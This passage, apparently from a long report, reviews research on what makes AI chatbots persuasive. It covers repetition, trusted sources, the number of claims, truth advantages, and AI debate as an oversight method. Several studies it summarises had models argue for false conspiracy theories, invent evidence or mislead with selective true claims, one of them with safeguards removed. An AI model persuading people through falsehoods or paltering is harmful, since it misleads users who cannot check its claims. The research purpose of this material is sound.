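It is often reasonable to believe a claim more because it keeps coming up. Zajdler and Schnuerch (2026) point out in *A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect* that a true claim has many false counterparts, and people typically encounter the true version more often than any one false version. Repetition becomes an unreliable guide when something other than truth determines how often people encounter a claim, such as an algorithm that selects what to show them based on what they engaged with before.

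Repetition is good evidence when it comes from independent speakers. One visitor's impression that the hens looked miserable took a listener's belief that they were stressed from 30% to 34%. If several visitors form such impressions independently, their likelihood ratios of 1.2 multiply:

odds after n reports = odds before × 1.2ⁿ

With ten visitors, the combined ratio is about 6.2, so her odds rise from 3:7 to about 2.7:1, and her belief to 73%. If one person visited the farm and nine others are passing on what he said, she also hears the same thing ten times, but the ratio is still 1.2 and her belief should stay at 34%.

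"Independent" here means that the visitors don't share a source of error. If the farmer showed all ten the same unusually clean shed, their reports would be stronger evidence than one report but weaker than ten independent ones. Someone who passes on another person's report can also add evidence by checking it first, as a vet would by examining the hens before repeating the visitor's remark.

People don't always keep track of how many different people they have heard an opinion from. Weaver and colleagues (2007) found that one person repeating an opinion can make it seem widely held. This can mislead even a listener who sensibly gives weight to majority opinion, because she misjudges what the majority thinks.

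Hearing from several speakers can also affect people's moral judgments by making a wrongdoing seem notorious. In five experiments with 3,939 people, Brady and Effron (2025), in *Affective and cognitive underpinnings of moral condemnation*, repeatedly exposed participants to corporate wrongdoings through three news outlets or individuals. Repetition dulled participants' feelings, which tended to make them more lenient, but it also suggested that the wrongdoing was attracting wide condemnation, which tended to make them harsher. In several of the experiments, the net effect was greater leniency. When the researchers stressed that each wrongdoing had drawn over a million negative reactions, the two effects cancelled out. Repetition across three outlets does show that a story has spread, but not that each newsroom checked it, since all three may have reprinted the same agency story.

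### One model and millions of listeners

Suppose one AI model tells millions of people in the imaginary country that caged hens are under chronic stress. A woman hears this from the model, then from a neighbour, a colleague and a newspaper columnist, who all asked the same model. If the model's answer has a likelihood ratio of 2, her belief should rise from 30% to 46%, but it will rise to 87% if she treats the four reports as independent evidence, each with that ratio.

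The model's answer might deserve much more weight than a neighbour's own impression, since it may draw on many studies the neighbour has never read, but she should still count it only once. The same problem affects the public as a whole. If a million people judged the evidence separately, many of their mistakes would cancel out in the average, whereas a mistake in a model they all rely on would push them in the same direction.

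Much of this is inference. Psychologists have measured the repetition effect with lists of statements, text messages and newspaper articles, and it may be larger or smaller in conversation with an AI system. A person who questions each claim as it comes up might be partly protected, at least for a day or two. It is also an assumption that people would mistake several users of one model for independent witnesses.

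The adviser should first check whether the model gives everyone much the same answer. She could ask it about cages several thousand times, in the words of many users, and have judges compare both the conclusions and the reasons. Then she could run a two-week experiment in which a claim about hens comes up once in some people's conversations and ten times in others', with the supporting evidence given only the first time. If the second group believed the claim more, the difference would be due to repetition.

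To test whether people give less weight to agreement that comes from a single source, she could show another group of participants four people who all say that caged hens are stressed, and tell half of the participants that all four got the claim from the same AI model. If both halves end up equally convinced, people are treating repetitions of one source's claim as independent evidence.

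## Separating reasons from other influences in AI conversations

The adviser can now measure the effects of argument quality, source and repetition, each in its own experiment. Her government will want to know which matters most, but she can't work that out from separate experiments, because their participants, topics and questions differ. She needs to vary argument quality, source and repetition in the same experiment.

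### One experiment, eight groups

Everyone in her experiment has two conversations with the same AI model, a week apart. The adviser gives the model either a strong or a weak argument against cages and instructs it to use no other. Half the participants believe a veterinary college runs the chatbot, and the other half believe an unknown company does. Half hear the argument in both conversations, and the other half talk about pets in the first and hear the argument only in the second. She assigns each of these three features at random, independently of the others, which makes eight groups in what researchers call a factorial design. A ninth group, the control, talks only about pets.

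The table gives invented results. Each number is how many points further a group moved toward thinking cages wrong than the control group did.

| Source and repetition | Weak argument | Strong argument |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown company, heard once | 2 | 8 |
| Unknown company, heard twice | 4 | 10 |
| Veterinary college, heard once | 6 | 12 |
| Veterinary college, heard twice | 8 | 14 |

The four groups with a strong argument moved 11 points on average and the four with a weak one moved 5, so strong arguments add 6 points. By the same method, the trusted source adds 4 points and repetition adds 2. Every participant counts toward all three estimates. If opinions have a standard deviation of 15 points after adjustment for participants' initial views, about 1,800 people across the eight groups would give the study an 80% chance of detecting the 2-point repetition effect.

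Without the control group, she would still find the 6, the 4 and the 2, but she wouldn't know that a weak argument heard once from an unknown company also moves people's opinions by 2 points.

The three effects may not simply add up. Suppose the college's name adds 7 points to a strong argument and only 1 to a weak one. The average is still 4, but strong arguments now add 9 points when they come from the college and 3 when they come from the company. A rational listener would show a pattern like this, since good evidence is worth more from a reliable speaker. Six of the points appear only when a strong argument comes from a trusted source, so they can't sensibly be divided between the two. She would need about 7,000 people to detect an interaction of 2 points.

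### Half of what?

In the original table, strong arguments account for 6 of the 12 points that the three features add, so the adviser might report that argument accounts for half the effect. That share depends on her materials as well as on the public, so the same public could have produced a different share with different materials. If she had chosen weak arguments so bad that they backfired, the gap between strong and weak might have been 9 points, raising argument's share to 60%. If she had compared the college with a company known for lying, the source might have added 12 points, lowering argument's share to 30%. If people had heard the argument eight times and each doubling added 2 points, repetition would have added 6, and argument's share would have been 38%.

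Standardising the effects doesn't solve this problem, because it adjusts for how much people's opinions vary but not for how different the two arguments or the two sources are.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 estimates from 7 studies comparing AI with human persuaders, with 17,422 participants in total. The average difference was almost zero (g = 0.02), but chance did not explain about three quarters of the variation between results. The studies used different models, formats and measures of persuasion, and Hölbling and colleagues say this makes the studies' results rarely comparable. A finding that AI is "as persuasive as humans" therefore depends on which AI and which humans the researchers chose.

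One way to reduce the problem is to compare each effect with its ideal size under the Bayesian benchmark. Suppose listeners are judging whether hens on a certain farm are stressed, and the arguments are the hormone test and the visitor's impression from the earlier examples. The speaker is right either 95% or 60% of the time, and listeners know which. An ideal listener who starts at 30% would move about 15 points further for the strong argument than for the weak one, averaged over the two speakers. She would move about 13 points further for the more reliable speaker, averaged over the two arguments, and no further when the same speaker repeats the same report. If real listeners show effects of 6 points for argument quality, 4 for the source and 2 for repetition, they have responded to argument quality at 40% of the ideal rate and to the source at about 30%, and all of the repetition effect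 is error. If the adviser chose a less accurate hormone test, the ideal effect would shrink along with the real one, so the comparison would depend less on her choice. But this works only for questions where she can calculate the ideal.

She could also collect several hundred arguments about cages from people's real conversations with AI, have experts rate them, and compare the better half with the worse half. She would choose sources and amounts of repetition in the same way. The resulting shares would describe only this public in this year, because they would change if the arguments in circulation changed, even if people responded to arguments as before. If nearly every argument people heard was good, for example, differences in quality would explain little of why some people changed their opinions more than others, even if everyone was very sensitive to quality.

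### Removing one ingredient at a time

The real study closest to the adviser's design is *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), which removed suspected causes one by one instead of varying them together. Its two experiments, with 2,193 American adults, were designed to find out why conversations with AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories. Costello had found this effect earlier, and also led the study in which AI argued for such theories.

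Participants described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and explained why. A language model summarised the theory in a sentence, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who gave at least 50, and the average rating was about 82. Participants then discussed the theory with GPT-4, which tried to change their minds in most versions, and rated their confidence again.

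| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Baseline: the AI argues with evidence and reasons | 10.9 |
| The AI aims to inform rather than persuade | 11.6 |
| The AI keeps its replies short | 13.8 |
| Participants know the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| The researchers present the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| The AI may not use evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

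Only the last version differed detectably from the baseline. The AI still told people that the theory was false, but it relied on stories, analogies and appeals to emotion, such as asking them to think of the victims of 9/11. It made 0.7 specific factual claims per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. Two changes to how the researchers measured belief made no detectable difference either.

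In the second experiment, a control group discussed another topic, such as cats and dogs, and their belief fell by 1.4 points. If a control group in the first experiment would have shown the same drop, the baseline conversation itself lowered belief by about 9.5 points and the version without evidence by about 2.4. On that assumption, roughly three quarters of the effect depended on evidence and reasoning.

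The second experiment also tested whether the effect required a conversation. With a newer model, GPT-5.2, belief fell by 14.6 points after a conversation and by 11.8 after a single message tailored to the person's theory. The message had an estimated 79% of the conversation's effect, with a plausible range of 58% to 101%. Most of the effect therefore doesn't require an AI that answers objections or wears people down.

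Trust in AI played a modest part. Across this experiment and two earlier ones, with 2,594 people, each extra point of trust on a seven-point scale was associated with a drop in belief about 2 points larger. People with fairly low trust (one standard deviation below average) still lowered their belief by about 11 points. Trust wasn't randomly assigned, so people who trust AI more may also differ in other ways. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) describes another experiment in which AI's arguments against conspiracy theories still worked on people who believed a human expert was writing them. Deference to AI therefore can't fully explain the effect, although people in that experiment may have deferred to the supposed expert instead.

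These results don't show that the other ingredients have no effect. In the first experiment, a difference from the baseline had to be about 6 or 7 points, more than half the baseline effect, to have an 80% chance of being detected. If the adviser's invented numbers were true, a study this size would probably miss both the 4-point source effect and the 2-point repetition effect. Costello and colleagues do estimate that each version except the one without evidence had at least a 97% probability of keeping at least half the baseline effect.

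Removing ingredients one at a time can also hide causes that substitute for each other. If an AI's apparent neutrality and its long, impressive replies are each enough to change people's minds, removing only one will make no difference. Only a version without either would reveal the effect. Costello and colleagues note that they didn't vary the ingredients in combination, and call for factorial experiments on the features of evidence, such as its amount, sourcing and personalisation.

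Banning evidence and reasoning also removed several things at once, including facts, citations, precision and logic. Another pair of experiments suggests that facts alone do not account for the effect. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) studied conspiracy theories about the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, within days of each event. A conversation with an AI lowered belief by about 7 points compared with a conversation on another topic, while a list of the known facts lowered it by only about 1.

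After the assassination attempt on Trump, little was known about the gunman's motives, so the AI had few facts to offer. It used evidence and logic less than in conversations about older conspiracy theories, and more often urged caution. Pointing out that too little is known to support a conclusion can give someone an excellent reason to doubt it, even though it adds no new facts.

### Facts in political arguments

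Lin and colleagues found a similar drop in election experiments published in *Nature* in 2025. They randomly assigned voters to chat with an AI that supported one of two leading candidates. According to Waldron, the AI moved opposing voters by about 10 points in Canada and Poland. Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads* reports that when the researchers stopped the AI from using facts, its effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland. If the 78% drop applies to the 10-point shift, about 2 points would remain in Poland.

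But the AI's factual claims weren't always accurate. Vargiu and Nai (2025) note in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that the AI made more inaccurate claims when it supported right-leaning candidates, even though the researchers had told it to stay truthful.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, measured how persuasion changes with the amount of information. Its experiments involved 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The researchers randomly varied the model's instructions, its training and whether it used information about the person. They then counted the checkable claims in each conversation.

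One study tested eight sets of instructions for the AI, including to tell stories, to appeal to the listener's moral values, and simply to be as persuasive as possible. The most effective instruction, to provide a lot of facts and evidence, moved opinion 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the simple instruction to persuade. Across the eight, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more opinion change. Giving the AI information about the person added less than half a point on average.

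The emphasis on information reduced accuracy. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers also picked out the conversations they expected to be most persuasive, given the model, training and instructions. These moved opinion by 15.9 points on average and contained 22 claims each, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average conversation.

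Inaccuracy may be a by-product of making many claims, rather than what makes a model persuasive. Waldron reports that David Rand, an author of both studies, suspects that a model pushed to give more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones. Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether inaccuracy itself persuades by telling one model to make information up. The model was no more persuasive, but its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so the test was weak. Across all their conditions, however, extra inaccurate claims were not linked to more persuasion once they accounted for the total number of claims.

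This is only partly reassuring. Lies had no detectable advantage, but the adviser hopes that truths are more persuasive. One of the study's training methods raised the share of accurate claims by 4.9 percentage points but made no detectable difference to persuasion.

The same study found a larger benefit from conversation than *Just the Facts* did. Talking to an AI moved political opinions 41% to 52% more than reading a 200-word message from one. The messages in *Just the Facts* answered each person's own reasons, which may be why they came closer to being as persuasive as a full conversation. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The measured benefit of conversation evidently depends on what researchers compare it with.

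### Beating the debaters

If the amount of information matters so much, AI should have a large advantage over people, who type slowly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional fundraisers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. Participants weren't told whether they were talking to a human or an AI, which limited how much that fact alone could sway them.

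The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, 4.6 points less than AI did. After 43 of the debaters had practised against the AI and seen what it would have said in their place, AI still led by 4.1 points.

The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers then made the AI match the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims it made fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants also rated its arguments as weaker and said they had learned less.

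The restriction changed the length of replies, their speed and the number of claims all at once, so we can't tell which mattered. It also removed the AI's ability to overwhelm people. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, rapid messages may leave people less chance to think of objections, much as distraction does. But they also found that the number of claims predicted persuasion very well across their groups of human and AI persuaders, and that it was a better predictor than the number of words.

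If each extra claim adds less than the one before, this result is consistent with *Just the Facts*, in which short replies contained a third fewer claims and were no less persuasive. Going from 12 claims to 37 is about 1.6 doublings, so if claims accounted for the whole 4.2-point difference between the slowed and normal AI, each doubling added about 2.6 points. The short replies in *Just the Facts* had 18 claims instead of 26, which would reduce the effect by about 1.5 points, far too little for that study to detect.

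The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. Within conversations, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. People's sense that their partner had made things up was barely correlated with the share of inaccurate claims (0.05).

Hackenburg and colleagues offer three explanations for why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include something that matters to the listener, or people may take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. People respond to the content of the claims in the first two explanations, but in the third they could be persuaded without judging any of them.

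The follow-up slightly supports the idea that people thought about what they heard. Dual-process theories predict that opinions formed with little thought fade faster. Five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as the humans did, although both remaining effects are small and imprecisely estimated.

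### Evidence and good evidence

In these experiments, people changed their opinions more when an AI offered evidence, and usually more still when it offered more evidence. This does not establish that they were responding to good reasons, because the argument-quality effect is the difference in persuasion between strong and weak arguments. *Just the Facts* and Lin and colleagues compared evidence with no evidence, and Hackenburg's teams mostly compared more claims with fewer.

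An invented example shows how two tests of whether people respond to reasons can give very different results. Suppose a conversation about cages moves people 2 points when the AI gives no evidence, 7 points when it makes three sound claims and 12 when it makes twelve, while three faulty claims move them 6 points and twelve faulty claims move them 11. If the adviser bans evidence, the effect falls from 12 points to 2, and people appear very responsive to reasons. If she instead replaces the sound claims with the same number of faulty ones, the effect falls by only 1 point. An AI that made twelve faulty claims would also move people more than an honest one that made three sound claims.

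It can be reasonable to be impressed by the amount of evidence. Someone who can't check each claim may reasonably suppose that there is more to be said for a true position, especially if most of the claims she hears are true, as most were in these studies. The amount of evidence is a less reliable guide when the speaker can produce plausible claims for either side in under a second.

There is some evidence that people respond to relevance, one of the usual criteria for a good argument. The AI that answered people's own reasons for believing a conspiracy theory changed their minds much more than a list of facts about the event did. But those facts were also presented as a list rather than in a conversation, so relevance may not fully explain the difference. The results on accuracy are discouraging, and soundness may be just as hard to judge, since the Dutch students overlooked flawed evidence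 about an exam.

Receiving good evidence from an AI also doesn't necessarily teach people to recognise it. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) had 67 people judge over a month whether news items were real, with and without an AI's help. People did 21% better with the AI's help, but by the fourth week their unaided judgments of new items were 15.3% worse than at the start. The study was small, and people judged only a few items at a time, but there was no sign that they were learning to evaluate evidence for themselves.

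The adviser should therefore vary the amount of evidence and its soundness separately. Some participants would hear three claims about hens and others twelve, and in each case the claims would be either sound or faulty. She would keep the replies equally long and fast for sound and faulty claims, and use errors that real AI systems make, such as inventing a figure or citing a study with no comparison group.

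## Checking whether true claims have the advantage

The experiments so far test how listeners respond to arguments. The adviser's second link requires true positions to have better arguments available than false ones. If a skilful speaker could make an equally good case for either side, people could respond to argument quality as they should and still end up believing whatever the speaker chose to defend.

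To check this link, she needs questions with known answers, so she can't use the question of whether cages are wrong. For each conversation, she tosses a coin to decide whether the persuader argues for the true answer or the false one. The truth advantage is the difference between how often persuaders succeed with true answers and how often they succeed with false ones. If speakers chose their own sides, they would mostly defend what they believed, and those who were right might also be better informed or more sincere.

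A researcher should compare only listeners who start out disagreeing with the speaker. Suppose 60 out of 100 people already know the right answer to a question. A truthful speaker persuades 50% of the 40 who are wrong, and a deceptive one persuades 40% of the 60 who are right, so the truth advantage is 10 percentage points. Yet the truthful speaker corrects 20 people while the deceptive one misleads 24, because more people started out right. If speakers take each side equally often, accuracy falls from 60% to 58%. Accuracy rises only if speakers take the true side at least about 55% of the time.

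### Answers that people can check

True claims have the greatest advantage when listeners can verify them for themselves. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20, so the ball must cost 5 cents.

In *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014) gave 42 students in Paris three problems of this kind. After each answer, the student read another student's short argument for either the right or the wrong solution. Students with a wrong answer read an argument for the right one 40 times and changed their minds in 18 of those cases. Students with the right answer read an argument for the wrong one 35 times, and none changed their minds.

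The researchers then used a puzzle in which Paul, who is married, looks at Linda, who looks at Patrick, who is unmarried. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her. Most people say it's impossible to tell, because they don't know whether Linda is married. A single argument persuaded 39% of the 166 people who had made this mistake and none of the 19 who had solved the puzzle. People who were more confident in the wrong answer were no less likely to give it up.

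In one follow-up experiment, the researchers asked instead whether a married person was looking at another *married* person. It really is impossible to tell, so the argument that had worked before is invalid. It persuaded 1 person out of 26, compared with 21 out of 50 when it was valid. This is a very clean test of argument quality, because the argument stayed the same and only its validity changed.

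Conversation works even better than a printed argument. Of 87 Swiss students, 22% solved the original puzzle alone and 63% solved it after talking in small groups. All 11 groups in which someone had already found the answer adopted it, although in 4 of them someone else was the most confident member. Trouche and colleagues left out one group that had rejected a member's right answer because "married" and "not married" don't cover everybody, which is a fair objection to the puzzle.

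Confidence mattered more on some problems. Among French ten-year-olds, 14 of 15 groups adopted the right answer on two arithmetic problems, but only 8 of 13 did on a problem about a stamp collector's trades. On the stamp problem, the most confident children's answers predicted the group's answer about as well as the correct children's did. Trouche and colleagues also describe an earlier study of adult pairs working on easy maths problems. When the more confident partner was wrong, 7 of 12 pairs adopted the wrong answer.

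The right answer seems to need discussion to spread. Claidière, Trouche and Mercier, in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, found that a surprising solution spread through large groups when people could argue about it, but hardly or not at all when they could only show each other their answers. According to *Reasoning and Argumentation*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, groups also reason better when their members share an incentive to get the answer right but disagree.

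Few arguments about hens can be checked the way these puzzles can. People can add up the prices to confirm that the ball costs 5 cents, but they can't work out for themselves whether 80% of caged hens have a stress hormone in their blood, so they can only decide whether to believe it.

### An AI that argues either way

The study by Costello and colleagues tested claims that listeners couldn't easily check. In its four experiments, 3,996 Americans talked to an AI that was randomly assigned to argue for or against a conspiracy theory. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so the AI was nearly always defending the true position when it argued against a theory.

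The table shows how far belief moved on a scale from 0 to 100. In every row except the third, the researchers allowed the AI to invent evidence.

| AI model | False claims when arguing for the theory | Rise in belief when arguing for it | Fall in belief when arguing against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | 27% | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 23% | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 6% | 4.6 | 11.0 |
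| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41% | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89% | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 82% | 20.9 | 18.5 |

In the first experiment, any truth advantage was probably no larger than one point. The three newer models in the table were more persuasive than GPT-4o, but on average they moved belief 20 points in either direction. Lying more didn't obviously help, since of the three, Gemini made the most false claims and raised belief the least.

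Novelty may help explain why people in the first experiment rated the misleading arguments as stronger. They gave the AI that argued for a theory 6.15 out of 10 for telling them things they hadn't heard before, compared with 5.14 for the AI that argued against it. Someone who has heard the official story many times may never have heard a fluent case for the alternative.

Instructing the AI to use only accurate and truthful arguments produced a truth advantage of about 6 points. Roughly half of that came from conversations in which the AI was supposed to promote a theory but didn't, and often argued against it instead. This happened in 15% of the conversations where it was told to promote a theory, and belief fell by 14 points in them. In the rest, the AI argued for the theory, but less successfully than before. GPT-5.2 behaved similarly without that instruction. When told to promote theories,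 it argued against most of them, and belief fell by 14 points. In both cases the advantage came largely from the AI's honesty, and the listeners may have been no better at spotting a bad argument than anyone else in the study.

However, an AI can be honest about each fact and still mislead people, which Costello and colleagues call paltering. For example, it could make cages sound kind by truthfully saying that they keep foxes out, without mentioning that the hens can't spread their wings. In the first three experiments, most of what the AI said in favour of the conspiracy theories was accurate. Even in the quarter of pro-conspiracy conversations with the most accurate claims, belief rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment, 11.5 in the second and 5.1 in the third.

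True claims had one advantage that the averages don't show. As noted earlier, very large shifts were more common when the AI argued against a theory, and the fourth experiment found the same. The AI that promoted theories persuaded many people that the theories might contain some truth, while the AI that argued against them persuaded fewer people but more often got them to drop the theory altogether.

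The false beliefs were also easy to undo. At the end of the first experiment, the researchers told people that the AI might have lied to them and used a second AI conversation to rebut its false claims. Belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. But people received this correction within minutes, along with a warning about their source. A citizen who picked up a false claim about hens in March might never hear a correction, or might hear one in September with no mention of where the claim came from.

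In the fourth experiment, people wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. After hearing the case against the theory, the share of people who would post in favour of it fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22. After hearing the case for it from Claude, Gemini or Grok, the share who would post in favour rose by only 4 to 9 points, even though their beliefs had moved just as far. If people pass on true beliefs more readily than false ones, the arguments in circulation will improve as the conversation spreads. But endorsing a conspiracy theory in public is more embarrassing than repeating a wrong figure about hens, so the adviser shouldn't count on people being as reluctant to share the wrong figure.

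### Listeners who already know something

Costello and colleagues deliberately chose people who were unsure, which could have hidden a truth advantage. The four experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest that this choice mattered. In the first, each participant's last conversation was about one of the science or logic questions they had felt least sure of, and the AI argued against their answer. The AI persuaded them 82% of the time when its answer was false and 76% when it was true, a difference that could easily be chance. The second experiment found no truth advantage on questions people were unsure about either.

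In the fourth experiment, people discussed questions they had felt sure about, and this time true answers had the advantage. Human advisers succeeded 65% of the time with true answers and 33% with false ones. GPT-5 succeeded 78% and 63% of the time, respectively, a smaller gap that was not quite statistically significant.

Jones and colleagues then combined 677 conversations from all four experiments in which an AI disagreed with the participant. They estimated a truth advantage of about 1 percentage point when participants had been 50% confident in their answer and 17 points when they had been 90% confident. Nearly all of the difference came from confident participants who were right, because they were hard to persuade. Confident participants who were wrong were persuaded almost as easily as unsure ones.

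This result is encouraging, but it applies to a minority of cases. Participants gave only 21% of their initial answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those answers were wrong. People also tend to ask an AI about things they don't know. For example, most adults in the imaginary country have views about cages, but few could say how many bones a caged hen breaks in a year.

The reasons themselves seem to produce the advantage. In the third experiment, some participants received only a recommendation from the AI, such as "The correct answer is A", and these hints were no more persuasive when right than when wrong. Some false positions also proved impossible to defend in conversation. One question was about when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would reach half its day-10 size. The AI that had to argue for day 5 instead of day 9 gave up 54% of the time. Without the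 conversations in which the AI gave up, the overall truth advantage in the combined data was no longer quite statistically significant, although its link with confidence remained. Newer models may give up less often. GPT-5 never did in 702 conversations, though the researchers had by then dropped the questions that caused the most trouble.

Human advisers may also find it hard to lie. When they had to argue against their own first answer, they succeeded 74% of the time if the new answer was true and 26% if it was false. When they argued for their first answer, the figures were 56% and 43%. An AI may have a similar bias towards the answer it would give if simply asked, which on these questions was usually true. If the AI's own answer were wrong, the same bias could give the wrong answer the advantage.

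### Persuaders with money at stake

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid quiz takers for correct answers and paid human persuaders when a quiz taker chose the answer they had argued for. The main experiment had 1,242 participants and used two-option questions on trivia, common misconceptions and forecasts. The persuader was either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and was randomly assigned on each question to argue for the right or wrong answer. A later experiment used DeepSeek v3.

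People who took the quiz alone got 70% right in the main experiment and 75% in the later one. The table shows how much each persuader changed that score. The last two columns divide each change by the share of people who could have moved in that direction.

| Persuader | Change when arguing for the right answer | Change when arguing for the wrong answer | Share of wrong answers corrected | Share of right answers lost |
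|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid humans | +7.8 points | −7.8 points | 26% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +12.2 points | −15.1 points | 41% | 22% |
| DeepSeek v3 | +8.3 points | −17.5 points | 34% | 23% |

Measured in points, true claims have no advantage over false ones and even seem to do worse. But without Claude, about 70% of its quiz takers would have been right and 30% wrong, so it had far more people to mislead than to correct. As a share of the people who could be moved in each direction, true claims persuaded nearly twice as many as false ones for Claude, and more than twice as many for the human persuaders. Some of that gap is probably because people who give a wrong answer are often guessing, so they have less reason to stick with it.

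The adviser can use the shares to judge whether arguments for the truth work better, and the points to judge whether the public ends up knowing more. If Claude had argued for each side half the time, people would have known slightly less than if they had never talked to it.

### Learning which adviser to trust

Listeners who can't judge an argument might still learn to judge the speaker. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants found out the right answer after each conversation. An AI that had been right four times in a row persuaded 95% of people on the last question, while one that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded 61%. In the second experiment, participants never found out the answers, and the AIs persuaded 90% and 89% respectively.

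People felt least sure about these last questions. The 21% reported earlier for a bad adviser, by contrast, came from questions they had answered correctly and confidently. People who were unsure mostly followed an adviser they had just seen fail four times.

Some participants who had no feedback did notice a problem with the bad adviser. They accepted fewer of its false claims in the early conversations, and in the second experiment they rated it as wrong more often than the good one. But on the last question they followed it as readily as the good one. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may have been sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

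People gave more weight to an AI's track record than to a human's. In the fourth experiment, with feedback, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of people after a perfect record and 55% after it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%. But the AI already persuaded people in 83% of first disagreements, before anyone could know how accurate it was, and a perfect record didn't reliably raise that rate.

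Liu and colleagues found some evidence that people can learn without being told the answers. Claude's success with wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, while its success with right answers didn't detectably change. After people had confidently seen through one of its false arguments, they followed it 60% of the time, down from 73%. Human persuaders showed no such drop. This was an exploratory analysis, and those who saw through Claude may have been harder to persuade from the start. Still, these quiz takers had money at stake on each answer, unlike the participants in the study by Jones and colleagues, and may have been more attentive.

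### Hearing both sides

In most of these experiments, listeners heard only one side. A false claim may sound fine until somebody answers it.

AI safety researchers have been testing for years whether true claims have the advantage. In 2018 Irving and colleagues proposed that people could supervise AI systems more knowledgeable than themselves by having two of them debate a question and judging which was right. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie. Tests usually compare debate with a single adviser who argues for the right answer half the time.

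*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises the early results, which were mixed. In 2022, short debates didn't help people answer questions about a long text. In 2023, debate beat a single adviser when the debaters could read a text the judge couldn't see. In 2024, one team found that debates between stronger AI models also helped weaker judges in that situation, while another found that without a hidden text, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes another finding from 2024, that judges agreed with a single adviser more often and became less accurate as the adviser got stronger.

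Newer studies have used judges who already hold an opinion. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 Americans with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The judges decided whether claims about the disease were true, questioned either one AI adviser or two opposed ones, and then decided again. Accuracy rose from 63% to 70% with two advisers and fell from 61% to 60% with one.

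The single adviser had a truth advantage. When it disagreed with a judge's first answer, it changed the judge's mind 75% of the time if it was right and 51% if it was wrong. But most judges' first answers were right, so it misled more judges than it corrected, as in the invented example at the start. A wrong adviser talked judges with mainstream views out of a correct answer 61% of the time and sceptics 39% of the time. Rahman and colleagues found that adding a second adviser protected the mainstream group most. That group's final accuracy was 15 points higher with two advisers than with one, while the sceptics' was 5 points higher, a difference that could have been due to chance.

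Carro and colleagues tested 507 people on little-known developments in science and technology. They arranged for about half to start with a false belief about the general topic, such as the belief that supersonic airliners never existed. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of each debate. Accuracy rose from 41% to 58% among people who read a debate and judged the question it covered, and went from 51% to 49% among those who talked to a single adviser.

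The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of debate. The debate group started 9 points below 50%, so its accuracy would have risen by that much if the debate had merely left everyone guessing. The single adviser's group started at 51%, so guessing would not have raised its accuracy. Still, Carro and colleagues had four groups read debates, and between 54% and 63% of each group chose the right answer afterwards, so guessing is unlikely to explain all four results. Debate probably helps, but it left around four judges in ten with the wrong answer.

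Discussing the debate afterwards did not make judges more accurate. In one group, 63% were right after reading the debate and 62% after discussing it with each other. The Swiss students gained a great deal from discussion, but any of them who had solved the puzzle could prove the answer to the others. Nobody can prove by reasoning alone what American policy on supersonic aircraft was in the 1970s. Counting votes worked better than discussion, and when the researchers gave confident judges more weight, groups chose the right answer 65% of the time.

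### Where the advantage comes from

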